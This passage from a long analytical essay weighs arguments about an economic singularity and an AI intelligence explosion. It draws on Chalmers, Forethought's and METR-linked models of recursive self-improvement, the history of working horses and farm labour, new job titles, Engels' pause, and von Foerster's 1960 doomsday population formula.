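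Hanson's argument requires the owner to spend or invest the money. That seems likely over the long run, since people rarely leave large sums idle for ever. It is less certain over a year or two, when nine households have already cut their spending and the owner has not yet decided what to build. The formal models cannot settle this. The economy in Korinek and Suh's model grows by 18% a year after wages collapse, but a single representative household receives all the wages and owns all the capital, so income cannot shift from one household to another. A slump is therefore more plausible if jobs vanish within months, as Chace expects, than if machines replace people over decades.

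The dispute also affects how the gains might be shared. In 2025 Chace argued that the owners of the machines would have a reason to accept heavy taxes, because they would have no customers left if everyone else starved. If Hanson is right, the owners could keep trading profitably with one another, and markets alone would not force them to support anyone else. Hanson allows that such an economy might be "ethically lamentable" and might strain the political system.

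## The argument that AI will improve itself beyond human understanding

AI research is paid work, so machines that could do every paid task could also improve AI. The case for the technological singularity depends on that one task. If AI took over the research, each improvement might make the next one easier, until people could no longer understand what the machines were doing.

In his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good concluded that a machine better than people at designing machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion, and that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

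"Unquestionably" was too strong. Such a machine might design one only slightly better than itself, and the next might take twice as long.

### Chalmers's three steps

The philosopher David Chalmers broke Good's argument into steps in *The Singularity* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

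1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. Soon after AI, there will be AI+.
3. Soon after AI+, there will be AI++.

To support the first claim, Chalmers pointed out that the brain is a machine and that evolution produced it without a plan. For AI+, he argued that people would probably build AI by a method they could improve to produce greater intelligence, such as machine learning. Having children also produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve that method in the same way. For AI++, he argued that a machine slightly better than people at designing machines could produce one slightly better than itself, and so on. This last argument works only if a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

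Every premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to design, such as a war or other disaster, or a lack of interest in building a successor. The most important objections concern limits on the ability itself, which are not defeaters. For example, if improvements became so hard to find that AI+ could not design anything much better than itself, the third premise would be false.

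Chalmers allowed centuries for "before long" and years or decades for "soon". His reply to 26 commentaries on the paper defines a singularity as a rapid rise to superintelligence, but a series of steps that each take decades need not be rapid. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers had given a talk on the argument without defining AI, AI+ or AI++. The written version defines them, but its comparison with mice gives no way to measure how far one machine is ahead of another, and the argument cannot support a claim about speed without a measurable quantity.

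### Speeding up or fizzling out

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson present an argument about AI improving itself in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. They suppose that AI has taken over all AI research and that the stock of computer hardware stays fixed, so any further progress has to come from software.

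The toy example starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. When it has written enough papers, the software becomes twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two researchers. Each doubling of efficiency requires more papers than the last. The number required triples each time in one version of the example and rises by half in the other.

| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers | Papers needed if they triple | Months | Papers needed if they rise by half | Months |
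|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Research gets harder in both versions, but the workforce doubles each time. If the number of papers needed more than doubles each time, progress slows. If it grows by less than that, progress speeds up, and in the right-hand columns infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

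The general version needs one number. Let R be the total research done so far, and let r be the number of times software capability doubles when R doubles once. Software capability is then proportional to R^r. Software that is twice as good does twice as much research in a month, so

dR/dt = kR^r

where k sets the pace. Each doubling of R requires twice as much new research as the one before, and the research happens 2^r times as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long. This is the equation for hyperbolic growth again, with r in place of 1 + e.

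| r | Time for each doubling of research, relative to the last | Time for each doubling of software, relative to the last | Blow-up if the first software doubling takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 1.35 | Never |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Never |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 0.89 | After about 9 months |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.63 | After less than 3 months |

If r is below 1, there is no explosion, but software could still improve very quickly for a year. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling of software takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in under a year. Forethought thinks the best AI systems have been improving at roughly this pace from software, hardware and spending combined. The thirtyfold improvement would start from machines that can already do all AI research.

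### How large is r?

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. The research group Epoch AI did this for computer vision and got a central estimate of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, its central estimates ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Forethought's best guess was between 1 and 4 for AI software today, and between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stopped growing.

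In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) started from the computer-vision figure and adjusted it for what they thought it left out.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods add further gains | 4 |
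| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware, with easy discoveries waiting at each new scale | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

Nearly every row relies on judgement. Without the doubling for capability, for example, the same adjustments give about 0.6, which is too low to sustain an explosion. Davidson and Houlden give a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and treat equal percentage changes within it as equally likely. This puts nearly 60% of the probability above 1, which is the source of their "~60%" chance that progress would at first accelerate.

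Davidson and Houlden also put the probability at about 60% that AI would make more than three years' worth of progress in less than one year, and at about 20% that it would make more than ten. OpenAI took three years to get from GPT-2, whose text was mostly incoherent, to ChatGPT. These results depend less on r than one might expect. Davidson and Houlden assume that AI replaces each human researcher with 30 copies that work 30 times as fast, which is 900 times as much labour. They guess that software would then improve 8 times as fast, with a range of 2 to 32, because the copies would duplicate one another's work and have to share the same chips. In their model, software has supplied half of recent AI progress, so the eightfold speedup alone would deliver four years of progress in one year, even if r were exactly 1.

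The later acceleration is gentler than the table of doubling times implies. When Davidson and Houlden allow for crowding among the copies, each doubling of software takes only about 3% less time than the last at their median values, compared with 11% under the simple equation. They call their exercise a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and don't put much faith in the specific numbers. Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data are weak, the models are misspecified, and only targeted experiments will settle the matter.

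### Is the loop strong enough now?

Forethought asks what would happen after AI took over all AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the help that AI already gives researchers is enough to make progress feed on itself. Tom Cunningham works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and most of his co-authors are academic economists. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up without any growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. That happens when the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

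(return to research) × (response of research to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to better algorithms) > 1

The return to research corresponds to r. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because the efficiency of algorithms and the total effort to improve them have both been roughly tripling every year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI systems. They estimate the third number at 6.5 from past models, so doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the score.

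The threshold for the remaining number is therefore 1/6.5, or about 0.15. At that threshold, each extra point of capability would make AI research about 15% more productive, and the extra research would eventually produce about one more point, which would produce another, and so on.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point of capability has actually made engineers about 9% faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies at that time had not shown that AI made engineers any faster, but Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold speed-up, which is about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. At that rate, a one-point improvement leads to about 0.6 of a further point, which leads to about 0.3, and so on until the gains die out. The feedback therefore roughly doubles the effect of any improvement.

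The fourfold figure is very likely too high, since it is the staff's own impression and writing code is only part of research. But the threshold is uncertain too. One of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list has algorithms becoming ten times as efficient every year, instead of three times. Using that estimate in their formula roughly doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7%, so the loop would already be sustaining itself. So their conclusion that it isn't depends on which estimate of past progress is right, and they stress that their calculation is very rough.

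They are more confident that AI's effect on research productivity is growing. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Forethought's estimates are also consistent with a loop that is not self-sustaining today, because better AI speeds up only part of the research while people still do much of it.

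### Harder ideas and physical limits

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes that there will be an intelligence explosion at all. He takes the hypothesis to be that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, and argues that its defenders haven't justified the rate of growth they assume. His reasons include that good ideas tend to become harder to find, that research runs into bottlenecks, and that there are physical limits.

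The best evidence on how hard new ideas are to find comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), they reported that keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in research productivity in farming and medicine. In nearly every area they studied, steady growth has needed an ever larger research effort.

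The equation already allows for this, because each doubling of software takes more research than the last at any value of r, and the size of the increase determines r. Eighteen times as many researchers is a little over four doublings, and over the same four decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times, which implies an r of roughly 5. Davidson reached similar figures from spending on chip research, with about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for the graphics chips used in AI. So r stayed well above 1 even though ideas for improving chips got much harder to find. This did not lead to explosive progress in chips, because chips did not produce the researchers who improved them.

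This reply doesn't account for improvements in equipment. Chip researchers had better instruments and larger factories every decade, and AI researchers had more computing power every year. If the equipment caused much of the progress, the historical figures overstate r for AI working on fixed hardware.

The objection that bottlenecks will slow progress is harder to answer. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if that process became free, training would still cost half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven progress to produce "growth spurts", in which AI progress accelerates and then stalls until AI can improve the other process. If AI could do every part of AI research, people would no longer hold up progress, though equipment still might.

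Physical limits mean that r must eventually fall to zero. Davidson and Houlden assume that it falls steadily as software approaches its limit. If r started at 1.2, it would drop below 1 after a sixth of the possible doublings, and progress would then begin to slow. How dramatic the explosion would be therefore depends on how far away the limit is. To estimate this, they start with the human brain, which uses perhaps 10²⁴ operations to learn over a lifetime. They assume that training the first AI able to take over AI research would take 10²⁸, so matching the brain's efficiency would be a 10,000-fold improvement. They think software could do better still, because the brain learns from little data, much of it irrelevant to any one job. They put the total room for improvement at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

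Five months earlier, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, which Davidson co-wrote, put the distance to the limit at 20 to 30 orders of magnitude for each of its feedback loops. Such estimates are little better than guesses. The paper also notes that the loops involving chips and chip factories could still take off if the software loop stalled.

### Chips, experiments and training time

AI researchers learn most of what they know by running experiments, which require chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research computing for the final training of its models and the rest for experiments. A million automated researchers with the same number of chips would spend much of their time waiting for results.

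Forethought replies that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments every year. Abundant AI labour could also find bugs before an experiment starts, choose experiments more carefully and stop each one as soon as the result is clear. Small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power.

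Other results of small experiments may not carry over so well. Algorithmic progress has mostly helped very large models. According to research cited by Cunningham and colleagues, training efficiency rose by a factor of 2.5 a year for frontier models, but only 1.5 for small ones. They give an extreme example in which an algorithm is useless until the developer has enough computing power to use it. If the supply of chips stopped growing, AI could keep inventing better algorithms without becoming more capable.

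Training the largest models also takes months, and an AI building its successor would have to wait just as long. Forethought answers that developers could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten the training. If training became 30 times as efficient, they could finish it in a third of the time and still train with the equivalent of ten times as much computing. The wait would then delay an explosion but not prevent it. The economist Phil Trammell, one of Cunningham's co-authors, also argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that a singularity could be delayed even after AI has taken over research, because some work cannot be done in parallel.

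People can also withhold the chips that AI needs. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such opposition is a defeater in Chalmers's sense, because it would stop machines from using an ability they had.

### Is intelligence a single scale?

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued that intelligence is a mixture of many abilities and that different minds have different mixtures. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no human could do. Kelly therefore rejects the idea of a single scale with mice at the bottom, people higher up and superintelligence at the top. If there is no such scale, "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning, and nothing can move up the scale without limit.

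The argument for an intelligence explosion works even if intelligence cannot be measured on a single scale. Chalmers observed that it needs only one ability that machines can use to build machines with more of it, and skill at AI research would be enough. Machines could keep improving at AI research even if they were bad at everything else.

But Kelly's objection then applies to what the loop produces. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. They think the narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, especially where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. AI might then produce astonishing mathematics while progressing slowly in messier fields. Narrow progress could still lead to broader abilities, for example if AI discovered how to learn a new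 job from a few examples. Without that, faster AI research would not produce superintelligence, which has to be broad.

### Which singularity would come first?

Chace expects the economic singularity first, though by 2025 he had narrowed the expected gap to a few years. He justified the gap by saying that "there is more to life than jobs". Machines could master everything people are paid for and still lack other human abilities. But AI research is a job, and an intelligence explosion requires only the ability to do it.

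Under Chace's strictest definition, the economic singularity requires machines to take over every paid task. That includes AI research, so machines must take over AI research before the economic singularity or at the same moment. Which singularity comes first then depends on whether machines reach superintelligence or master the remaining jobs sooner. If r is low or chips are scarce, they could master the remaining jobs first. If r is high, superintelligence could arrive while people still do some paid work, such as plumbing.

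There are good reasons to expect AI research to be automated early. The work is done on computers, AI developers understand it better than any other job, and they can use a new model for it without waiting for customers or regulators. Other firms are slower to adopt AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over three years.

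Such inertia delays the day when most people have no jobs, which was Chace's 2025 definition, but not the day when machines could do every task more cheaply than people, which is his 2026 definition. The need to build robots does delay that day. A superintelligence might design excellent robots within weeks, but somebody would still have to build the factories to make them.

The looser definitions favour Chace's original order, because less capable machines could meet them. *Three AI Futures*, an opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*, doubts that AI will reach general intelligence, because nobody knows how to represent common sense in a computer. It still warns of an "automation singularity" in which uncaring machines run companies and governments.

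### How much time each order would leave

If the economic singularity came decades before the technological one, governments would have time to see wages fall, try ways of supporting people and correct their mistakes. People would still understand the machines well enough to control them, and the loss of jobs would be a warning that something larger might follow.

If the gap between the two singularities were only a few years, governments would have to replace most people's incomes while AI was approaching superintelligence. Agreeing on a tax on the owners of machines could take longer than that. Chace's demand for a plan in advance makes the most sense in this case.

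If the technological singularity came first, there might be no warning in the labour market, because most people would still have jobs. The early signs would appear inside a few laboratories. On Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions, software that now doubles in capability every three months would start doubling about every eleven days. Decisions about who controls the machines and how to check that they are safe would be urgent, while plans for supporting people without work could perhaps wait, since wages and taxes would still be coming in.

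Forethought designed its proposals for that case. Developers would measure how fast their software was improving and report it to trusted outsiders. They would test whether each new model could automate AI research, and would agree in advance not to let progress exceed a limit, such as five times its recent pace, until they had specific safeguards in place.

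## Evidence from history: horses, farm workers and new kinds of job

Economists who doubt that AI will end paid work point to two centuries in which machines took over one job after another and people kept finding new ones. Chace agrees that they are "mostly right about the past", but names horses as an exception. He wrote that 22 million horses were working in the United States in 1915, and that the country has two million today.

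### Counting the horses

Chace's figures are about right for horses on farms. The Twentieth Century's blog post *1938* (2013) says American farms had 21.4 million horses at the peak in 1915. The US Department of Agriculture's *2022 Census of Agriculture* counted 2.4 million horses and ponies on farms. But many horses now live elsewhere, and the American Horse Council's *2023 Economic Impact Study* gives 6.65 million for the whole country.

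People now use horses mostly for sport, recreation or therapy, according to the American Horse Council Foundation's *Economic Impact Report 2023*. The number still pulling ploughs and wagons, the work Chace means, is probably far below two million, so if anything he understates how much work horses lost.

Kilby (2007), in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*, gives a series that includes mules.

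| Year | Horses and mules (millions) | Change since 1915 |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.5 | |
| 1915 | 26.5 | |
| 1920 | 25.2 | −5% |
| 1930 | 18.9 | −29% |
| 1940 | 13.9 | −47% |
| 1950 | 7.6 | −71% |
| 1960 | 3.1 | −88% |

The decline took 45 years. It started slowly because early tractors could plough but could not weed around a growing crop. The first tractor that could do both went on sale in 1924. The work disappeared somewhat faster than the animals. Csorba (1959) found in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a government report, that two-thirds of the farms still working horses or mules in 1956 used them on fewer than ten days a year. Even so, machines replaced horses task by task over decades, a pattern that Chace thinks people will not follow.

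### Railways and tractors

Demand for horses had survived several earlier waves of new technology. The LessWrong essay *Learning more from horse employment history* describes what happened in England. A horse towing a canal boat could move fifty times as much as a horse pulling a cart, and some observers expected canals to make most transport horses redundant. Cheaper transport increased the amount of freight instead, and the total demand for horses held steady or grew. Railways then destroyed the long-distance coach trade. The number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. In the United States, mechanisation increased the need for horses in the nineteenth century because they powered many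 of the new machines, according to a University of Pennsylvania account of working horses.

The railway replaced horses at one task but made them more useful at others, whereas tractors and lorries eventually replaced them at nearly everything. In 1915, when the number of horses peaked, farmers could still read in a tractor sales booklet that they would always need some horses for light jobs.

Comparative advantage did not keep horses employed, because their work had to cover the cost of keeping them. Transport Geography's *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900* quotes a passage on England's working horses, whose number peaked at 3.25 million in 1901. According to the passage, there was always some wage at which all of them could have kept their jobs, but it was too low to pay for their feed. Feed became cheaper as tractors spread, and the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. In the comments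 on the LessWrong essay, its author suggests that this was not enough because stabling, veterinary care and the farmer's time did not become cheaper too. For people, housing could similarly remain too expensive.

### How people differ from horses

The most important difference between horses and people is that people can learn an enormous range of work. Horses could move from pulling coaches to pulling delivery carts, but they could not learn a very different job. A machine therefore has to do much more to replace people everywhere than to replace horses. This advantage would disappear if machines could learn new work as readily as people can.

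Unlike horses, people can also own property and vote. A person with a pension fund owns a small part of the machines, and voters can tax the people who own the rest. These advantages affect how well people would live without jobs, but they do little to preserve jobs, except where voters reserve some for people by law.

Hanson argued that the owners of machines can spend what workers no longer earn, so it matters less that horses, unlike workers, bought nothing. Some customers will still want a human, just as racing and pony rides still require a real horse. Kilby thinks the number of American horses has risen since its low point in the 1950s, as recreation replaced farm work. But the latest national figure is only a quarter of the 1915 peak, which suggests that such preferences can support some jobs but nowhere near full employment.

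Owners could also reduce the number of horses as demand fell. They presumably bred fewer, and they had many slaughtered. According to Csorba's figures, animal-food plants took 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940 and 49% in 1956. The human population does not shrink because employers need fewer workers, so an equal fall in demand for workers would cause low pay or unemployment instead.

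The history of horses disproves the idea that economic laws guarantee every worker a job that pays enough to live on, but it doesn't show whether AI will affect people as the railway affected horses or as the tractor did.

### How many of today's jobs are new?

In 2016 Chace argued that history does not support the optimists' expectation that new occupations will replace any jobs machines take over. He claimed that 80% of the job categories in official American statistics already existed in 1900, and that 90% of American workers were in jobs that existed then. He named no study, so both numbers are hard to check.

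Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) seem to find the opposite in *New Frontiers*. They estimate that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles added to the census index since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% among production workers.

The two claims rest on different definitions of new work. Clerks match Americans' job descriptions on census forms to an index of some 30,000 detailed titles, which the Census Bureau groups into a few hundred broad occupations. Autor and colleagues count "solar photovoltaic electrician" as new work because it entered the index in 2018, but under the broad categories it is an electrician's job, and electricians existed in 1900. The different starting dates do not explain the gap, since counting from 1900 should turn up more new work than counting from 1940.

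Many of the new titles describe existing specialities that had grown. "Mental-health counselor" entered the index in 1970 and "Sommelier" in 2010, though people already did both jobs. The 60% is also approximate, because the Census Bureau doesn't publish the number of people with each title. If 60 of an occupation's 100 titles are new, Autor and colleagues assume that 60% of its workers do new work. When they checked this method against complete records from 1940, occupations with more new titles did have more workers in those titles, but less than proportionately, so the true figure may be lower.

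It is even harder to tell whether new work is appearing faster or more slowly than it used to. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, calculate from the *New Frontiers* data that job titles added in the 1980s accounted for 3.8% of work in 1990, and those added in the 1990s for 11.4% in 2000. They also cite an earlier study in which Jeffrey Lin, using a different baseline, found that the share fell from 8.2% to 4.4% between the same two years.

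The detailed titles are the better test of Chace's 2016 argument that people displaced by machines would not find enough new work. A laid-off factory worker who learns to install solar panels has found a job, whether or not statisticians put it in an old category. The 90% figure, if it is right, even counts against Chace's argument. It would mean that after a century of tractors, assembly lines and computers, most people still work in occupations that existed before any of them, so many of the people who left farms and factories must have found work in those occupations.

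The broad categories better fit his later argument that machines will do the new jobs too. If installing solar panels takes the same abilities as other electrical work, a robot that could do one could soon do the other.

*New Frontiers* also tests where new work comes from. Autor and colleagues compared the text of American patents since 1920 with descriptions of jobs. They classed a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers did, as a 1976 patent for a mail-processing machine did. They classed it as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produced, as did a 1999 patent for a method of repairing fingernails, which gave nail technicians another service to sell. A patent could be both. New job titles appeared where there was more augmentation. Automation did not produce new titles, and it reduced employment in the occupations it affected.

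Past job creation therefore depended on other inventions and on growing demand, and did not follow automatically from automation. Autor and colleagues find signs that since 1980 automation has reduced demand for labour more strongly than it did before, while augmentation has not increased demand any more strongly. They caution that their measures are too imprecise for a definite conclusion.

### What happened to workers

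In 1900 roughly two in five American workers worked on farms, and fewer than one in fifty do now. This is the optimists' strongest example, because machines destroyed most of the jobs in the country's largest occupation without causing permanent mass unemployment. Csorba's report gives part of the reason. Small farms were merging into larger ones that could afford machinery, and for two decades jobs elsewhere had sped this up by giving farmers other work. Horses and mules lasted longest in the South, where labour was cheap and many farms were too small to justify a tractor. Farm workers left partly because machines replaced them and partly because they could find better work, so a similar transition would require better work that still needs people.

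Britain's experience during the Industrial Revolution was worse. Allen (2009) found in *Engels' pause* that real wages stagnated in the first half of the nineteenth century while output per worker grew, the rate of profit doubled, and profits took a larger share of national income. He named the pause after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of English workers in the 1840s. According to Allen's figures, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (2019), output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

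In an earlier version of the paper, Allen explains the pause with a model in which investment depends on property owners' savings. While machines were new and capital was scarce, the owners of capital did very well. This explanation resembles Korinek and Suh's result that wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation.

Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, agrees that workers' purchasing power lagged behind output but disputes that profits absorbed the difference. He measures wages against the price of what workers made as well as the price of what they bought. Suppose a weaver makes 10% more cloth and her pay rises enough to buy 10% more cloth, but the price of bread rises as much as her pay. She receives the same share of what she produces but can't buy any more bread. Crafts finds that wages kept up with productivity when measured against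 the price of what workers made, so labour's share of national income changed little. He attributes slow wage growth to slow technological progress, and advises anyone who wants an example of rapid labour-saving technology hurting labour's share to "look elsewhere".

Whether Allen or Crafts is right, a weaver who started work in 1800 could easily have died before wages recovered. Their dispute matters for AI because Chace fears that a small minority will own most of the wealth. If Allen is right, a milder version of this has already happened, and it lasted for two generations before wages caught up. If Crafts is right, the pause in wage growth is a poor precedent for a period of very fast progress.

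Esposito and Zhang find a similar but shorter delay in the early decades of computing. They compared American industries by how exposed their occupations were to automation patents. By 1982, in industries with exposure one standard deviation above average, firms that existed before 1977 had lost jobs equal to about 5% of the industry's 1978 employment, relative to an industry with average exposure. Newer firms had offset less than 1%. By 1998 newer firms seemed to have offset more than half of a larger loss, but the margins of error were bigger than the estimates, so the later recovery is much less well established than the early losses.

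### The alarms of the 1930s and 1964

In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes warned of a new disease, "technological unemployment", which would spread if people found ways to save labour faster than they found new uses for it. He considered it temporary and predicted that within a century people would work about fifteen hours a week. By 1933 about a quarter of American workers were unemployed, mainly because spending had collapsed, though many people blamed machines. By 1944 wartime demand had pushed unemployment below 2%, even though machines had improved.

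The next alarm was closer to Chace's. In March 1964 a committee whose members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The committee thought cybernation would allow almost unlimited production with less and less human labour. It argued that jobs could then no longer distribute income, so the government should guarantee everyone an adequate income. Unemployment fell from an average of 5.2% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969. A government commission on automation reported in 1966 that weak demand, not faster technological progress, had caused the high unemployment of the preceding years.

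The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses in the same year, half a century before Chace did. His warning seemed to be coming true in 1982, when American unemployment passed 10%, but unemployment has generally been far lower since. Median real wages have not fallen as he feared, though the LessWrong essay notes that they have barely risen above their 1979 level.

In both the 1930s and the early 1960s, people mistook the effects of weak demand for the effects of machines. Those mistakes are a good reason to doubt claims of technological unemployment made during a slump, but a weaker reason to think it will never happen. In 1831 the owner of an English coach service predicted the "annihilation" of his trade, and for the next seventy years anyone who expected machines to make horses redundant was wrong. By 1900, such predictions had failed for horses as consistently as they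 have failed for people so far.

### Muscle and thought

Chace sets this record aside mainly because earlier machines mostly replaced physical labour, while AI replaces mental work. When machines took over lifting and digging, people could move to jobs that required judgement, language or calculation. If machines take over those jobs too, people may have no other kind of work to move to.

But machines have been replacing some kinds of thought for decades. Computers took over calculation and record-keeping that had employed large numbers of clerks. The cash machines that Narayanan cites took over routine work in banks, and Wladawsky-Berger (2024) describes how information technology enabled more of the staff to sell loans, mortgages and investments. Esposito and Zhang found only small, imprecise effects of computing on industries with a lot of routine mental work. However, *New Frontiers*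 finds that much less new work has appeared in clerical and production jobs since 1980. For workers without a college education, low-paid personal and health services have made up most of the difference. So far, cognitive automation has done more to worsen the jobs available to these workers than to leave them without work.

The history of horses also suggests that Chace's distinction between machines that replace muscle and machines that replace thought is the wrong one. The railway and the tractor both replaced muscle, yet horses prospered alongside the railway and not the tractor, because the tractor could do much more of the work that horses could do. Similarly, a calculator replaces some thought but leaves a bookkeeper plenty of other thinking to do. AI would break the historical pattern if it could do nearly all the thinking that people can do.

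Chace argues that the past is no guide to the future, because if it were, "we would not be able to fly". Flight shows that something can happen for the first time, but not that any particular thing will. Inventors also failed for centuries to build a perpetual-motion machine, and their failures were a reliable guide to later attempts. The difference is that by 1903 the Wright brothers had an engine light and powerful enough to lift an aeroplane, whereas nobody has found a way around the conservation of energy.

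The equivalent for AI would be evidence that the conditions that kept people employed no longer hold. In the past, people could learn new tasks that machines could not yet do, and enough of those tasks paid a living wage. That record would be a poor guide if firms gave new kinds of work to machines from the start, if AI learned new tasks faster than people could retrain for them, or if machines became so cheap that the remaining work paid people less than they need to live on. The fate of the horses shows that all this is possible, but only evidence about AI itself can show whether it is happening.

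## Evidence from long-run trends in technology and output

Some writers try to predict the date of a singularity by fitting a formula to the history of a quantity such as population, output or computing power. They then extend the formula until it reaches infinity or a level they consider decisive. The date predicted by the most famous attempt has already passed.

### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

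Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a paper in the journal *Science*, fitted a formula to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958:

N = (1.79 × 10¹¹) / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year, so the second bracket is the number of years left until November 2026, when it reaches zero and N becomes infinite. Because the exponent is close to 1, each doubling of the population takes about half of the remaining time. With 200 years left, the next doubling takes about 100 years, and the one after that takes about 50.

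The exact day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke, and the stated margin of error was five and a half years either way. He also did not expect an infinite population. The paper argued for reducing births before the population could no longer follow the curve.

On average the formula missed the 24 estimates by only about 7%. Von Foerster and colleagues also calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence available in his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The errors shrank largely because the date was getting closer. Charlemagne had about 1,200 years to go and Napoleon about 220, so the error was always between roughly an eighth and a quarter of the time remaining. The errors were also measured against the date that the full set of data gave, not against an observed event.

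The table compares the formula with the population milestones in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| About 1800 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 2022 | 37 | 8 |

People disagree about when the formula failed. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that population growth peaked in the early 1960s, almost as soon as the paper came out. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the obvious divergence to the late 1970s. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the population still exceeded the formula's prediction in 1994. The historian Alan MacEachern thinks it began to lag in about 1993, according to UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity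 collapse prediction did not come true*.

Separating the population's growth rate from its total size resolves most of the disagreement. The formula required growth of 1.5% a year in 1960, 3% in 1994 and 10% by 2017. Actual growth averaged 1.7% between 1974 and 1987 and 1.3% after that. But the population was initially several hundred million above the formula's figure, so it took about thirty years to fall below it. During those years the forecast looked excellent, although growth had already stopped accelerating.

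### Why it fitted, and why it stopped

Von Foerster and colleagues thought people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can communicate and cooperate against nature, so a larger population should grow faster. Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, prefer an explanation by the economist Michael Kremer. In Kremer's model, technology limits how many people the land can feed, so population grows as fast as technology does. Technology grows in proportion to the number of people who might invent something.

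Suppose the population rises from 10 million to 100 million. With ten times as many inventors, technology improves ten times as fast, so the population's percentage growth rate is also ten times as high. The population therefore adds a hundred times as many people each year. This follows the equation for hyperbolic growth again, with e equal to 1.

Critics have objected that ancient Tasmanians and Central Asians did not share inventions, so "world population" was not a single system. Korotayev and Malkov reply that most people lived in a connected belt across North Africa and Eurasia, through which crops, the wheel and ironworking spread. Tasmania had only a few thousand people, not enough to affect the total.

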